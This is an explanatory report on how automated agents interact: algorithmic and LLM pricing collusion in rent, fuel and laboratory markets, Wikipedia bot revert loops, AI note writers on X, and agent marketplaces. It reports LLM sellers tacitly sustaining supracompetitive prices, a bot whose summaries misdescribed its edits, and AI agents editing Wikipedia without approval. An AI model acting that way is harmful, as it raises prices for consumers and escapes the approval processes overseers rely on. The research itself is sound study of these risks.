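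The courts haven't answered this question either. A federal court has approved a settlement worth nearly $360 million for renters, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. It covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. According to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the defendants deny wrongdoing and the two sides settled to avoid the cost and risk of further litigation. Because the sum was negotiated, it isn't a reliable measure of how much rents rose.

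The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, in August 2024 and settled in November 2025. A court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents and must not train its models on data from active leases. According to ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation first drew attention to the software, the company must also remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts or align competitors' prices, and a monitor will check its compliance.

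Several states are still suing. In September 2026 they argued that the federal deal with RealPage doesn't end their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Around the end of that month, the court refused to throw out the case. The District of Columbia has a separate suit, but a judge has cancelled the jury trial set for March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

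The federal settlement weakens the feedback loop but leaves the shared cause in place, because landlords can still take advice from the same program. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, tells them to carry on "mostly with business as usual". Restricting data can also weaken competition. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) found this in a petrol market where an antitrust settlement cut one firm off from detailed data on its rivals' prices. It happened because a firm that can't see its rivals' price cuts is in effect committed to its own price. That case differs from RealPage's because the other petrol firms kept their data.

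### What competition law covers

In most countries, whether firms have broken competition law depends on whether they agreed or communicated, not on whether prices are high. Using an algorithm to carry out an agreement is plainly illegal. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *AI and collusion* (2026) gives the example of two online poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the agreement. The authority also says that passing sensitive information through a shared supplier can break UK law, even if the competitors never speak to each other.

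Competition law is harder to apply to programs that only react to public prices. Clark and Ershov say that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative breaks no competition law in most jurisdictions, so the Amazon resets and the German petrol margins may well be lawful. They suggest that authorities could test an algorithm in simulated markets and look for rules that punish price cuts. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that existing US law covers such cases as a form of tacit agreement, and that courts could order firms not to use particular algorithms without having to set prices themselves. In the UK, the competition authority can sometimes act through a market investigation without proving that the firms had any understanding with each other.

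Some American states have passed laws that directly address shared pricing software. In October 2025, New York banned rent-setting software that coordinates prices among landlords, and California extended its antitrust law to pricing algorithms shared by competitors in any industry.

### Few sellers or many

Two sellers priced the textbook, the German effect was measurable in markets of two or three stations, and Amazon's resets worked when there were fewer than six serious competitors. These cases don't show what dozens of independent pricing programs would do to each other. More sellers make it harder for a reset to succeed, but they don't hinder a shared adviser, which can send the same recommendation to a thousand landlords as easily as to two.

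In *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins*, Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger population of about 15,000 petrol stations across Germany. In March 2026 the national average price rose and fell seven or eight times a day. Many stations must have changed their prices in step, because rises and falls at random times would cancel out in the average. However, six companies account for 84% of sales, so a few head offices with similar timetables could produce this synchrony without any station reacting to a nearby competitor.

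On 1 April 2026 Germany began allowing fuel stations to raise prices only at noon, which left one price cycle a day. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, while diesel margins showed no clear change. Jung and colleagues mention that predictable timing could make tacit coordination easier, but they compared only the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after it. The change also came a month into an oil crisis, and they had no unaffected stations for comparison. The effect was shrinking by the end of the two weeks after the change. To learn how large numbers of pricing programs behave together, researchers would need a market with many independent owners and a record like Friberg's of who runs which software.

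## Experiments on whether learning agents keep prices high

Researchers studying Amazon sellers and German petrol stations had to infer how the pricing programs worked and what prices would have been without them. In a laboratory market, researchers choose the programs and can calculate the competitive price exactly.

### A pricing game with two sellers

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price at the same time in every round. The table shows their profits in one round, with the first seller's profit listed first.

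| | Second seller: high | Second seller: low |
|---|---|---|
| First seller: high | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| First seller: low | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

In a single round, a seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other seller does. It earns 3.5 rather than 3 if the other charges the high price, and 2 rather than 1.5 if the other charges the low price. The low price is therefore the competitive price, and both sellers earn 2 when they charge it. The high price is the joint-profit price because the sellers' combined earnings are highest when both charge it.

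Repetition gives the rival a chance to respond. Suppose both sellers charge the high price until one undercuts, and then both charge the low price for good. Undercutting now gains 0.5 once and costs 1 in every later round. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much a seller values a dollar of profit in the next round compared with a dollar now. The high price can last if

δ ≥ (3.5 − 3) / (3.5 − 2) = 1/3

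A seller that cares only about the current round (δ = 0) will always undercut. If the rival notices a cut only with probability d, the condition becomes δ ≥ 0.5 / (0.5 + d), so with a 10% chance of detection both sellers need a δ of at least 0.83. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves general versions of both conditions. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers with no agreement keep prices high because they expect retaliation.

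### Q-learning and the forced price cut

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues tested whether programs could learn to retaliate by themselves. They used a market in which each unit costs $1 to supply, and seller i's share of the potential customers is

qᵢ = exp[4(2 − pᵢ)] / {1 + Σⱼ exp[4(2 − pⱼ)]}

Here pᵢ is the seller's price, the sum runs over all sellers, and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. With two sellers, the competitive price is $1.47 and the joint-profit price is $1.92. Most later experiments with LLMs use the same market, so their prices are easy to compare.

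Calvano's sellers used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of values. Each row is a situation, in this case the two prices of the previous round, and each column is a price the seller could charge next. The entry estimates all future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the program updates one entry:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the new row)

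The learning rate α is often 0.15 and δ is often 0.95. With the profits from the small table above, charging the low price forever is worth 2 / (1 − 0.95) = 40. Suppose an entry for the high price is also 40, the seller tries that price and earns 3, and the best entry in the new row is 50. The entry for the high price then rises to 0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × (3 + 0.95 × 50), or about 41.6. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but it sometimes explores by picking a price at random, and it does this less often over time.

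The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level and typically captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit available from perfect coordination. Calvano's team then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and both returned to the high price over the next several rounds. This response is better evidence of retaliation than the high prices, which could have other causes.

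The main practical objection is that Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands or millions of rounds. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds take 57 years. A firm could train its program in a simulated market first, but real competitors would behave differently from the simulated ones. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) add that competing firms would have to choose the same kind of algorithm without consulting each other.

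A second objection is that high prices that look collusive can come from too little exploration, as Abada and Lambin (2023) showed. The programs may stop trying other prices before they learn that undercutting is profitable. The outcome also depends on the details of the algorithm, especially whether it learns from the profits that other prices would have earned.

### Language models as sellers

LLMs avoid the training problem because they already know a good deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 past rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not give it the demand formula or tell it that the rival was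 a program.

The team ran the game 21 times with each of two prompts. One told the agents not to take actions that "undermine profitability", and the other mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged $1.69 with the undercutting prompt, about halfway between the competitive and joint-profit prices. With the profitability prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above $1.92, and profits came close to the maximum. Agents with either prompt always answered yes when asked whether undercutting sells more, so a difference in knowledge does not explain the gap.

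A third prompt said that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which should make high prices harder to sustain. The average price hardly changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than with the second prompt.

GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, gave similar results in February 2026. Two agents given the first prompt charged $1.79 on average, and each earned about 27 cents per potential customer. Each would have earned 22 cents at the competitive price and 34 cents at the joint-profit price.

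To test whether written concerns about price wars kept prices up, Fish and colleagues rewound the GPT-4 runs to an early round and replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a price about 4 cents higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. Concerns about price wars therefore probably contributed to the high prices, although 4 cents is small compared with the gap of at least 20 cents between the average and competitive prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

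The evidence that the agents retaliated is weaker. With the first prompt, a seller whose rival had charged 10 cents less in the previous round lowered its own price by about 1 cent. With the second, it lowered its price by 0.2 cents. These responses are too small to deter price cuts, although Fish and colleagues see them as a system of rewards and punishments. If the response under the first prompt held for larger cuts, a seller that permanently cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 would bring its rival's price down only to about $1.87, and would earn 16% more in every round from then on. Agents may react more strongly to a large cut than to everyday changes, and a forced cut like Calvano's could test this.

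### What happens when the sellers differ

Keppo and colleagues tested whether prices stay high when the sellers differ. Their agents used an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, in the same market, with ten runs for each combination. "Patient" agents had a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompts, and "impatient" ones had 0.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Above the competitive price for that many sellers |
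|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The last column corrects the competitive price used for comparison. Keppo and colleagues measured every price against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the demand formula gives $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. After the correction, four sellers priced about as far above the competitive price as two did. Three sellers charged exactly $2.00, which is the price that maximizes their joint profit but also a round number. The figure for five sellers understates their average price because it uses the lowest of the five final prices.

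More sellers made prices less stable. A run counted as settled once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. Settling took about 195 rounds with two sellers and 542 with four, and never happened within 1,000 rounds with five. Pairs of impatient agents also settled, but at the competitive price, so settling does not by itself show collusion.

Some of the remaining price rise in the mixed pairs can also be explained without collusion. In one typical run, the seller that could not see its rival's prices picked $1.60 almost at the start and stayed there, failing to find a better price. The other seller charged $1.55, close to the best single-round reply of about $1.53. Similarly, a patient agent charged about $1.65 against an impatient one, and the best single-round reply to that price is about $1.55.

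Pairs of an LLM and a trained Q-learning program never settled on stable prices. Prices were 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning program's table was frozen and 8% above when it kept learning, again counting only the lower final price. Mixing algorithms was therefore clearly less effective at preventing high prices than at preventing stable ones. Prices stayed 21% above the competitive level for a pair of models with 32 and 14 billion parameters, although this pair took more than twice as long to settle as two copies of the larger model.

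Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, using five runs for each. Two patient agents set prices 57% above the competitive level. Differences between agents still lowered prices, but only to 36% above that level when patience differed and 42% when access to data differed. The two patient agents also set prices too high to maximise their own profit. At their average price of $2.31, each would earn only about 7% more than at the competitive price, and far less than at $1.92. Telling the agents to avoid collusion brought prices down to about $1.04, barely above cost.

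Mixing models from different companies does not reliably lower prices. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four sellers with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from coordination, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none, because its prices drifted above the level that maximizes joint profit. As a group, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model ones, but the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive.

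In the mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five, which gave its rivals little reason to keep their prices up.

### Two sellers advised by one model

Prices can stay high without retaliation if both sellers take advice from the same LLM. Cao and Hu (2026) model this in *LLM Collusion* with a game, and the small table gives one possible set of profits. In each round, the LLM favours the high price with probability θ and the low price otherwise. Each seller then receives and follows advice that matches this preference with probability ρ, called the output fidelity. Mismatches occur independently for each seller.

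If θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85, the two sellers receive the same advice 74.5% of the time. A seller told to charge the high price earns 0.745 × 3 + 0.255 × 1.5, or about 2.62 on average. A seller told to charge the low price earns 0.255 × 3.5 + 0.745 × 2, or about 2.38. High-price advice appears to work better, so θ rises when the provider retrains the LLM on these results. If ρ = 0.7 instead, the sellers receive the same advice 58% of the time. A seller then earns an average of 2.37 when told to charge the high price and 2.63 when told to charge the low price, so θ falls.

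A single seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival charges. High-price advice looks more profitable only because a seller who gets it usually has a rival who got it too. The retraining rule treats this correlation, which comes from a shared cause, as if the high price had earned the extra profit.

The fidelity at which high prices become possible is

ρ_c = ½[1 + √((2 − r)/r)]

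where r is the profit from two high prices divided by the profit from two low ones. In the table r is 3/2, which gives a threshold of about 0.79. Below it, θ always falls to zero. At a fidelity of 0.85, θ settles at about 0.85 if it starts above 0.15, and sellers then charge the high price in about 74% of rounds. If θ starts below 0.15, it falls to zero. Firms that reduce the randomness of an LLM's output to get consistent advice therefore raise the risk of high prices.

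Infrequent retraining also makes high prices more likely, because chance plays a smaller part when the provider averages over more rounds. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each of several batch sizes, starting at θ = 0.5 with a fidelity of 0.85. Prices ended up high in 15% of runs when retraining followed every round, and in all runs when it followed every 64 rounds. In a revised version of the same work, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu (2026) conclude that using several AI providers, adding noise to the advice or ignoring some of it all push the market towards competition. Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, reach a compatible result in another theoretical model, finding that customers are worse off when firms' algorithms are more closely correlated.

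The weakest assumption is that providers retrain the model on the results of its price advice. Providers do collect users' conversations, but they would also have to measure which advice earned more and adjust the model accordingly. Without that step, a shared LLM can still give sellers similar advice, but no mechanism in the model raises the recommended prices over time.

### Strategy, shared tendency or failure to learn

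High prices in these experiments could come from a strategy of retaliating against price cuts, a tendency the models share, or the agents' failure to find the more profitable lower price. These explanations predict different outcomes as the number of sellers grows. For Calvano's market, the next table shows how much a seller gains in one round by making the most profitable cut from the joint-profit price, and how patient sellers must be to forgo that gain if a cut ends the high prices for good.

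| Sellers | Gain from the best cut | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 77% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 220% | 0.75 |

If strategy is what keeps prices high, high prices should be harder to sustain with more sellers. But agents with a discount factor of 0.95 are patient enough to sustain them even in a market of ten, so impatience can't explain why the five LLM sellers never settled. They may have had more trouble agreeing on a price or working out whom to follow.

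If prices are high because the agents have failed to learn, they should also fall as the number of sellers rises, as long as the agents experiment, because a gain of 220% is much easier to discover than one of 22%. So lower prices with more sellers do not by themselves show that the agents were colluding. Calvano's programs captured 85% of the extra profit with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four, which fits both explanations. The evidence for strategy in that study is the programs' retaliation after the forced price cut, even if poor exploration helped them arrive at that behaviour.

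If sellers share a tendency to charge high prices, adding another should change little, because an eleventh copy of a model that tends to charge $2.00 will probably charge $2.00 too. In Cao and Hu's model, the effect of adding sellers depends on fidelity. When the LLM favours the high price, all ten sellers receive that advice 90% of the time at a fidelity of 0.99, but only 20% of the time at 0.85. Cao and Hu leave open how this would change the threshold.

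How a model tends to price under a given prompt seems to explain more of LLM sellers' high prices than any other factor. In Lee's uniform markets with four sellers, profits ranged from 24% to 79% of the available gain depending on the model, and in Fish and colleagues' experiment, a sentence or two in the prompt changed prices considerably. Retaliation was weak where researchers measured it. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5-mini both charged prices above the level that maximizes joint profit, which are hard to explain as a successful strategy and look more like failures to learn.

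More capable models might learn faster. In tests by the consultancy Keystone, o3-mini agents in a two-seller market reached the competitive price within 500 to 700 rounds, while GPT-4o agents took longer and sometimes had not reached it after 3,000. GPT-5.2's high prices do not necessarily contradict this, because Fish and colleagues stopped after 300 rounds. Lee stopped after 200. Longer runs with current models would show whether their prices eventually fall.

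Another useful experiment would pair an LLM agent with a seller whose price is fixed at $1.47. The agent would soon have hundreds of rounds of evidence that this rival neither punishes price cuts nor follows price increases. If the agent still charged $1.80, strategy would be a poor explanation for its high price.

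## Bots that undo each other's work on Wikipedia and in moderation

Unlike pricing programs, the bots that maintain Wikipedia have nothing to gain by reacting to each other. Nearly all of them follow simple rules meant to help, yet some pairs have undone each other's edits for years. Researchers have disagreed about how common this is since 2017, when two studies of largely the same kind of records reached almost opposite conclusions.

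A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits the encyclopedia from its own account, doing repetitive jobs such as repairing links or removing vandalism. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, report that bots are usually less than 0.1% of editors but made about 15% of all edits in 2014. A revert is an edit that restores an earlier version of a page, undoing any changes made since. To find reverts, researchers compute a short fingerprint of the page's whole text after every edit. If the fingerprints after edits 10 and 12 match, edit 12 reverted edit 11.

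### How two bots get stuck

Mathbot kept alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and FrescoBot tidied the code of links. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, describe how they collided:

1. Mathbot adds a link to the philosopher Xenocrates. Its code gives the name twice, once as the page to open and once as the text to display.
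2. FrescoBot, which comes round every month or two, sees that the two names are identical and deletes one.
3. At its next daily update, Mathbot puts the longer code back.
4. FrescoBot returns a month or two later and deletes the name again.

FrescoBot and Mathbot made 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012. The slower bot limited how often this happened. If FrescoBot visited every six weeks, it made 20 visits in those 30 months, and if Mathbot reverted it each time, the total would be about 40. Readers would not have noticed the changes, because both versions display the same link.

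Either bot would have stopped if it had been working alone. Together, they could stop only at a page that both would leave unchanged, and no version of the list satisfied both rules. The endless editing was therefore a group effect, produced by a feedback loop. The loop is milder than the one that drove up the price of the fly textbook, because it only switches a page between two states.

Bots with compatible rules can also undo each other's work if their data conflict. In August 2009 Wikipedia's editors decided to rename the category "Super NES games" to "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games". An administrator told Cydebot to move the articles, but forgot to remove an old instruction on the new category's page that pointed back to the original name. RussBot, whose job was to follow such instructions, moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer noticed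 and removed the instruction.

The most intense case came from a bug in CyberBot II, which was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links. In July 2016 it began deleting part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, restored the missing part, and CyberBot II deleted it again. The two bots made 41 reverts in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and 396 across 15 pages.

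### The case that bots fight

To find out how common such episodes were, Tsvetkova and colleagues collected every edit in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from its launch in 2001 to 2010 (2011 for some editions). They identified 1,549 bots and recorded who had reverted whom and when.

Over about ten years, each bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each human editor reverted other humans 3 times. Bots averaged 24 such reverts each on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia.

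These averages mostly reflect how much bots edit. The gap between German and Portuguese bots disappeared once the team accounted for Portuguese bots making more edits. Reverts were also a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's, and even 105 reverts in ten years is less than one a month.

The team's stronger evidence concerns timing and reciprocity. Successive reverts between two bots were typically about a month apart, whereas those between two people clustered around 2 minutes, 24 hours and a year. To measure reciprocity, the team counted how often the reverting side changed:

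reciprocity = changes of side / (total reverts − 1)

If A and B take turns making five reverts, reciprocity is 4/4, or 1. If A makes the first three and B the last two, reciprocity is only 1/4, although their totals are almost equal. Bots scored higher than people, whose disputes were usually one-sided.

Tsvetkova and colleagues read this as evidence of "sterile 'fights'" that could go on for years, and blamed the lack of a formal way for bot owners to coordinate. They noted that bots maintaining links between language editions caused most of the reverts. In early 2013 many editions began to get these links from a shared database, Wikidata, and the team believed the conflict had ended there.

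### The same kind of reverts, read in context

Geiger and Halfaker had each edited Wikipedia for more than ten years, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs it. That gave them useful knowledge and perhaps a stake in the answer, but they published their data and code. Because the original data lacked details they needed, they built a new dataset covering seven languages up to the end of 2016. It contained 924,945 reverts of one bot by another, 561,936 of them in articles.

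They first checked whether these reverts looked like fights. Half of the reverts in articles undid an edit at least 62 days old. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that article.

This is compatible with the high reciprocity in the earlier study, because Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at each pair on one article at a time. If Xqbot undoes an edit by DarknessBot on one page in March, and DarknessBot undoes one by Xqbot on another page in April, the pair looks reciprocal across all articles, although the two bots have not gone back and forth on either page.

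Next, Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by purpose. English Wikipedia requires bots to explain each edit in a summary. The researchers wrote more than 60 search patterns for these summaries, checked random samples of the matching edits by hand, and refined the patterns. They also read selected cases in full, along with the discussions around them.

Updating links between languages and fixing double redirects, both routine maintenance, accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. A redirect sends readers from an alternative title to the article. If someone renames the article, its old title becomes a redirect, so earlier redirects now point to another redirect, and bots correct them.

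The press had described one of these cases as a fight between Xqbot and DarknessBot. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. This appears in the records as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, but both bots ran the same code and were meant to produce the same result. The redirect changed back because human editors had changed the title.

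How much conflict remains depends on the test. I calculated the first two shares in this table from Geiger and Halfaker's counts:

| Reverts that might be conflict | Share of bot-bot reverts in articles |
|---|---|
| The pair made more than one revert on the same article | 6.0% |
| The same, and the revert came within 180 days | 5.5% |
| The revert was not identified as routine | 3.5% |
| All of these conditions together | 0.5% |

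Geiger and Halfaker conclude that conflict makes up at most 4% of the reverts and probably about 0.5%. The lower figure looks slightly too low. They had already labelled 1.39% of the reverts in English articles as fights, and those roughly 3,400 reverts alone are 0.6% of the total for all seven languages. The combined test excludes about half of them, some of which may be one-off repairs after a malfunction rather than fights.

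Summaries are also an imperfect guide because they reflect what a developer meant a bot to do. While CyberBot II was deleting references, it still described its edits as rescuing them. Most of the quick back-and-forth reverts in the table's second row had summaries about links or redirects, and Geiger and Halfaker counted all of those as routine. Some could have been real disagreements, such as bots applying different languages' naming rules. But even if all of them were, the share would be only 5.5%, so the main conclusion holds.

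### Why counting reverts is not enough

A better test is whether one bot working alone would have made the same changes. Xqbot could have updated the Japanese-American redirect both times, and its second edit would then have reverted its first. The renaming caused both edits, and the bots had no meaningful influence on each other. By contrast, FrescoBot working alone would have shortened the link to Xenocrates only once.

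Applying the test requires knowing what each edit was for. In March 2013 a bot called Addbot removed 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. It was deleting language links that Wikidata had made redundant, with the community's approval, but by a simple count this would be the largest bot war in Wikipedia's history. On the page where English Wikipedia's users report vandals, bots reverted one another 54,946 times, mainly because some bots post reports and others remove them once an administrator has dealt with them.

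*Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a later student project by Newcomb and Mangane, examined four busy bots in January 2019 and found malfunctions but no conflict between bots. RonBot, for example, had wrongly labelled many footballers as having no listed position. When people reverted AnomieBOT's edits to articles, they removed a person's edit at the same time in 93% of cases, so these reverts usually came from disputes between people. However, the project counted only reverts made within 24 hours, so it would have missed most of the slow loop between Mathbot and FrescoBot.

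### Approval, speed limits and blocking

Wikipedia's bots work under rules that most online agents don't face. On English Wikipedia, a developer must describe a specific task to the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of developers and other editors, before a bot may edit articles. The bot's operator must then answer complaints, or the committee can withdraw approval. Any administrator can block a malfunctioning bot, and English Wikipedia had about 1,250 administrators in 2017.

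The bot policy also usually requires at least ten seconds between edits, or five for bots that fight vandalism. This limits how much damage a bot can do before someone notices, but it does little to prevent loops. A bot that edits every ten seconds can make 8,640 edits a day, while AnomieBOT and CyberBot II set their record on one page with only about ten reverts a day. The limit is also unlikely to explain the typical one-month gap between reverts, which is better explained by how often bots revisit pages.

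Approval didn't prevent these loops either. Mathbot and FrescoBot did what their developers intended, and the problem appeared only when both worked on the same list. It took people more than two years to notice, but the fix was quick once someone raised the problem on a discussion page. CyberBot II's developer switched it off soon after complaints, repaired it and restarted it.

Wikipedia's editors had already identified and resolved every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. That is a good record, but it is unclear how much Wikipedia's bot rules contributed, because nobody has compared Wikipedia with a similar site that lacks them. The rules also depend on operators coming forward. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation said that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit Wikipedia without approval (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

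### AI writers on Community Notes

Newer agents moderate content by writing notes about it. On the social network X, volunteers propose short notes that correct or explain posts, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm displays a note if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to propose notes too, but human ratings still determine which ones appear.

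R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 24 active AI writers in the seven months to March 2026. They wrote 7.4% of all notes, and X displayed 18.0% of their notes and 8.9% of notes written by people. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator.

Eight accounts are not necessarily eight independent agents. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six dominant AI writers. X's Community Notes team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, the Community Writer, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026 this one system, which uses several accounts, proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those that people rated helpful enough to display.

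The Community Writer consists of several models that act on one another's output. One picks posts likely to need a note. Two versions of the language model Grok each draft up to three notes, and another model chooses the best draft from each. Other models then reject drafts that seem unnecessary, poorly sourced or unlikely to succeed. After submission, a simpler program checks the human ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings.

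The revision step has the most potential to run out of control. If a note has not earned a helpful rating after one hour, and again after three, the system tries to write a better one. A filter then compares the old and new versions and blocks changes that add little. In June the system drafted revisions for 35,993 posts, submitted them for only 1,363 and had a note displayed on 78. Without the filter and the limit of two attempts, volunteers could have faced a stream of nearly identical notes.

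There is also a limit on the number of notes an AI writer can submit, which depends on its record:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes counted

If people rate 15 of a writer's 100 notes helpful and 5 unhelpful, and reach no verdict on the rest, the hit rate is 10% and the writer may submit 50 notes a day. At a hit rate of 20%, the limit is 500 notes a day. Unlike Wikipedia's fixed delay, this rule slows down a writer whose work gets worse.

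### What is known about loops among moderators

The revision figures measure how AI models act on AI output, but all those models belong to one system with one designer. Much less is known about how separate AI writers affect each other. Miller and colleagues compare the Community Writer only with all other AI writers as a group. When another AI writer had also proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer's note came first 95% of the time, excluding notes it had deleted. This shows which was faster, but not whether the later writers responded to the earlier note.

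Miller and colleagues also found that 42% of posts with a displayed note had notes only from AI. They infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. That may be true for some posts, but people might not have written notes on others anyway. Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a separate field test, run from November 2025 to January 2026, that compared 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with 1,332 by people on the same posts. They warn that raters may learn something from one note before judging the next, which would let writers influence each other indirectly. They left out notes by other AI writers, so their study can't show whether this happens between AI systems.

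A loop like Mathbot's is impossible here, because an AI writer can delete its own notes but not anyone else's. A subtler loop is possible inside the Community Writer, though nobody has shown that it happens. One of the Community Writer's filters compares each draft with the system's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures, and the failures include notes the system deleted. If the system deletes a good note after three unlucky ratings, the filter may reject similar drafts before people can rate them and correct the mistake.

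Other arrangements are still experiments or plans. DiResta's own note writer uses several models that check one another's work, but DiResta approves each note before submission. According to Indicator, X said in early 2026 that people would refine notes proposed by bots. Hutchinson (2026) reported in November, in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, that X is also testing software that detects and labels AI-generated posts. AI posters could respond by changing their style to avoid detection, and the detector could adapt in turn, but there are no data yet on whether this happens. There is also no good field evidence of a runaway loop among LLM moderators, or between LLM moderators and agents that write posts.

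X can already measure how much a second AI note changes the way people judge the first. In June, when both versions of Grok produced an acceptable note for a post, the Community Writer submitted the second note on only a randomly chosen 10% of such posts. X could compare how people rated the first note on those posts and on the other 90%.

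## Agent marketplaces and who wins the sale

In a two-sided agent marketplace, one agent shops for a customer and another sells for a business. The two can complete a sale without human approval, unlike the AI writers on Community Notes, whose proposals people still vote on. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated marketplace that Microsoft researchers built.

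### One order, from search to payment

Alice Babel, one of the simulation's invented customers, wants a crispy flautas plate from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Alice's order might go like this (the replies and prices are made up):

1. Alice's agent searches for "crispy flautas" and gets a list of restaurant names with short descriptions.
2. It messages some of the restaurants to ask about the dish, the seating and the music. Each restaurant's agent looks up the answers in its own records.
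3. One restaurant's agent sends a formal proposal of one flautas plate for $10.
4. Alice's agent pays, which accepts the proposal and completes the order.

The study scores each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, Alice's value is $22, and the $10 plate gives her a utility of $12. A $9 plate at a restaurant without live music gives her a utility of −$9. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' utilities.

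### Why longer lists led to worse choices

The main experiments had 100 customer agents and 300 business agents in two markets, one for Mexican food and one for building contractors. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. Stronger models have since replaced them.

With ideal search, where each agent started with the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. With realistic search, agents wrote their own queries and paged through lists based on matching words in menus. The proprietary models still did better than always buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, whatever its amenities. But they did not beat a random pick from the restaurants that met every requirement, so good search results mattered more than the agent's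 ability.

The team also varied how many search results an agent received. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary of the study, gives approximate welfare figures for the restaurant market, where the maximum was about 2,200:

| Model | 3 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
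| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

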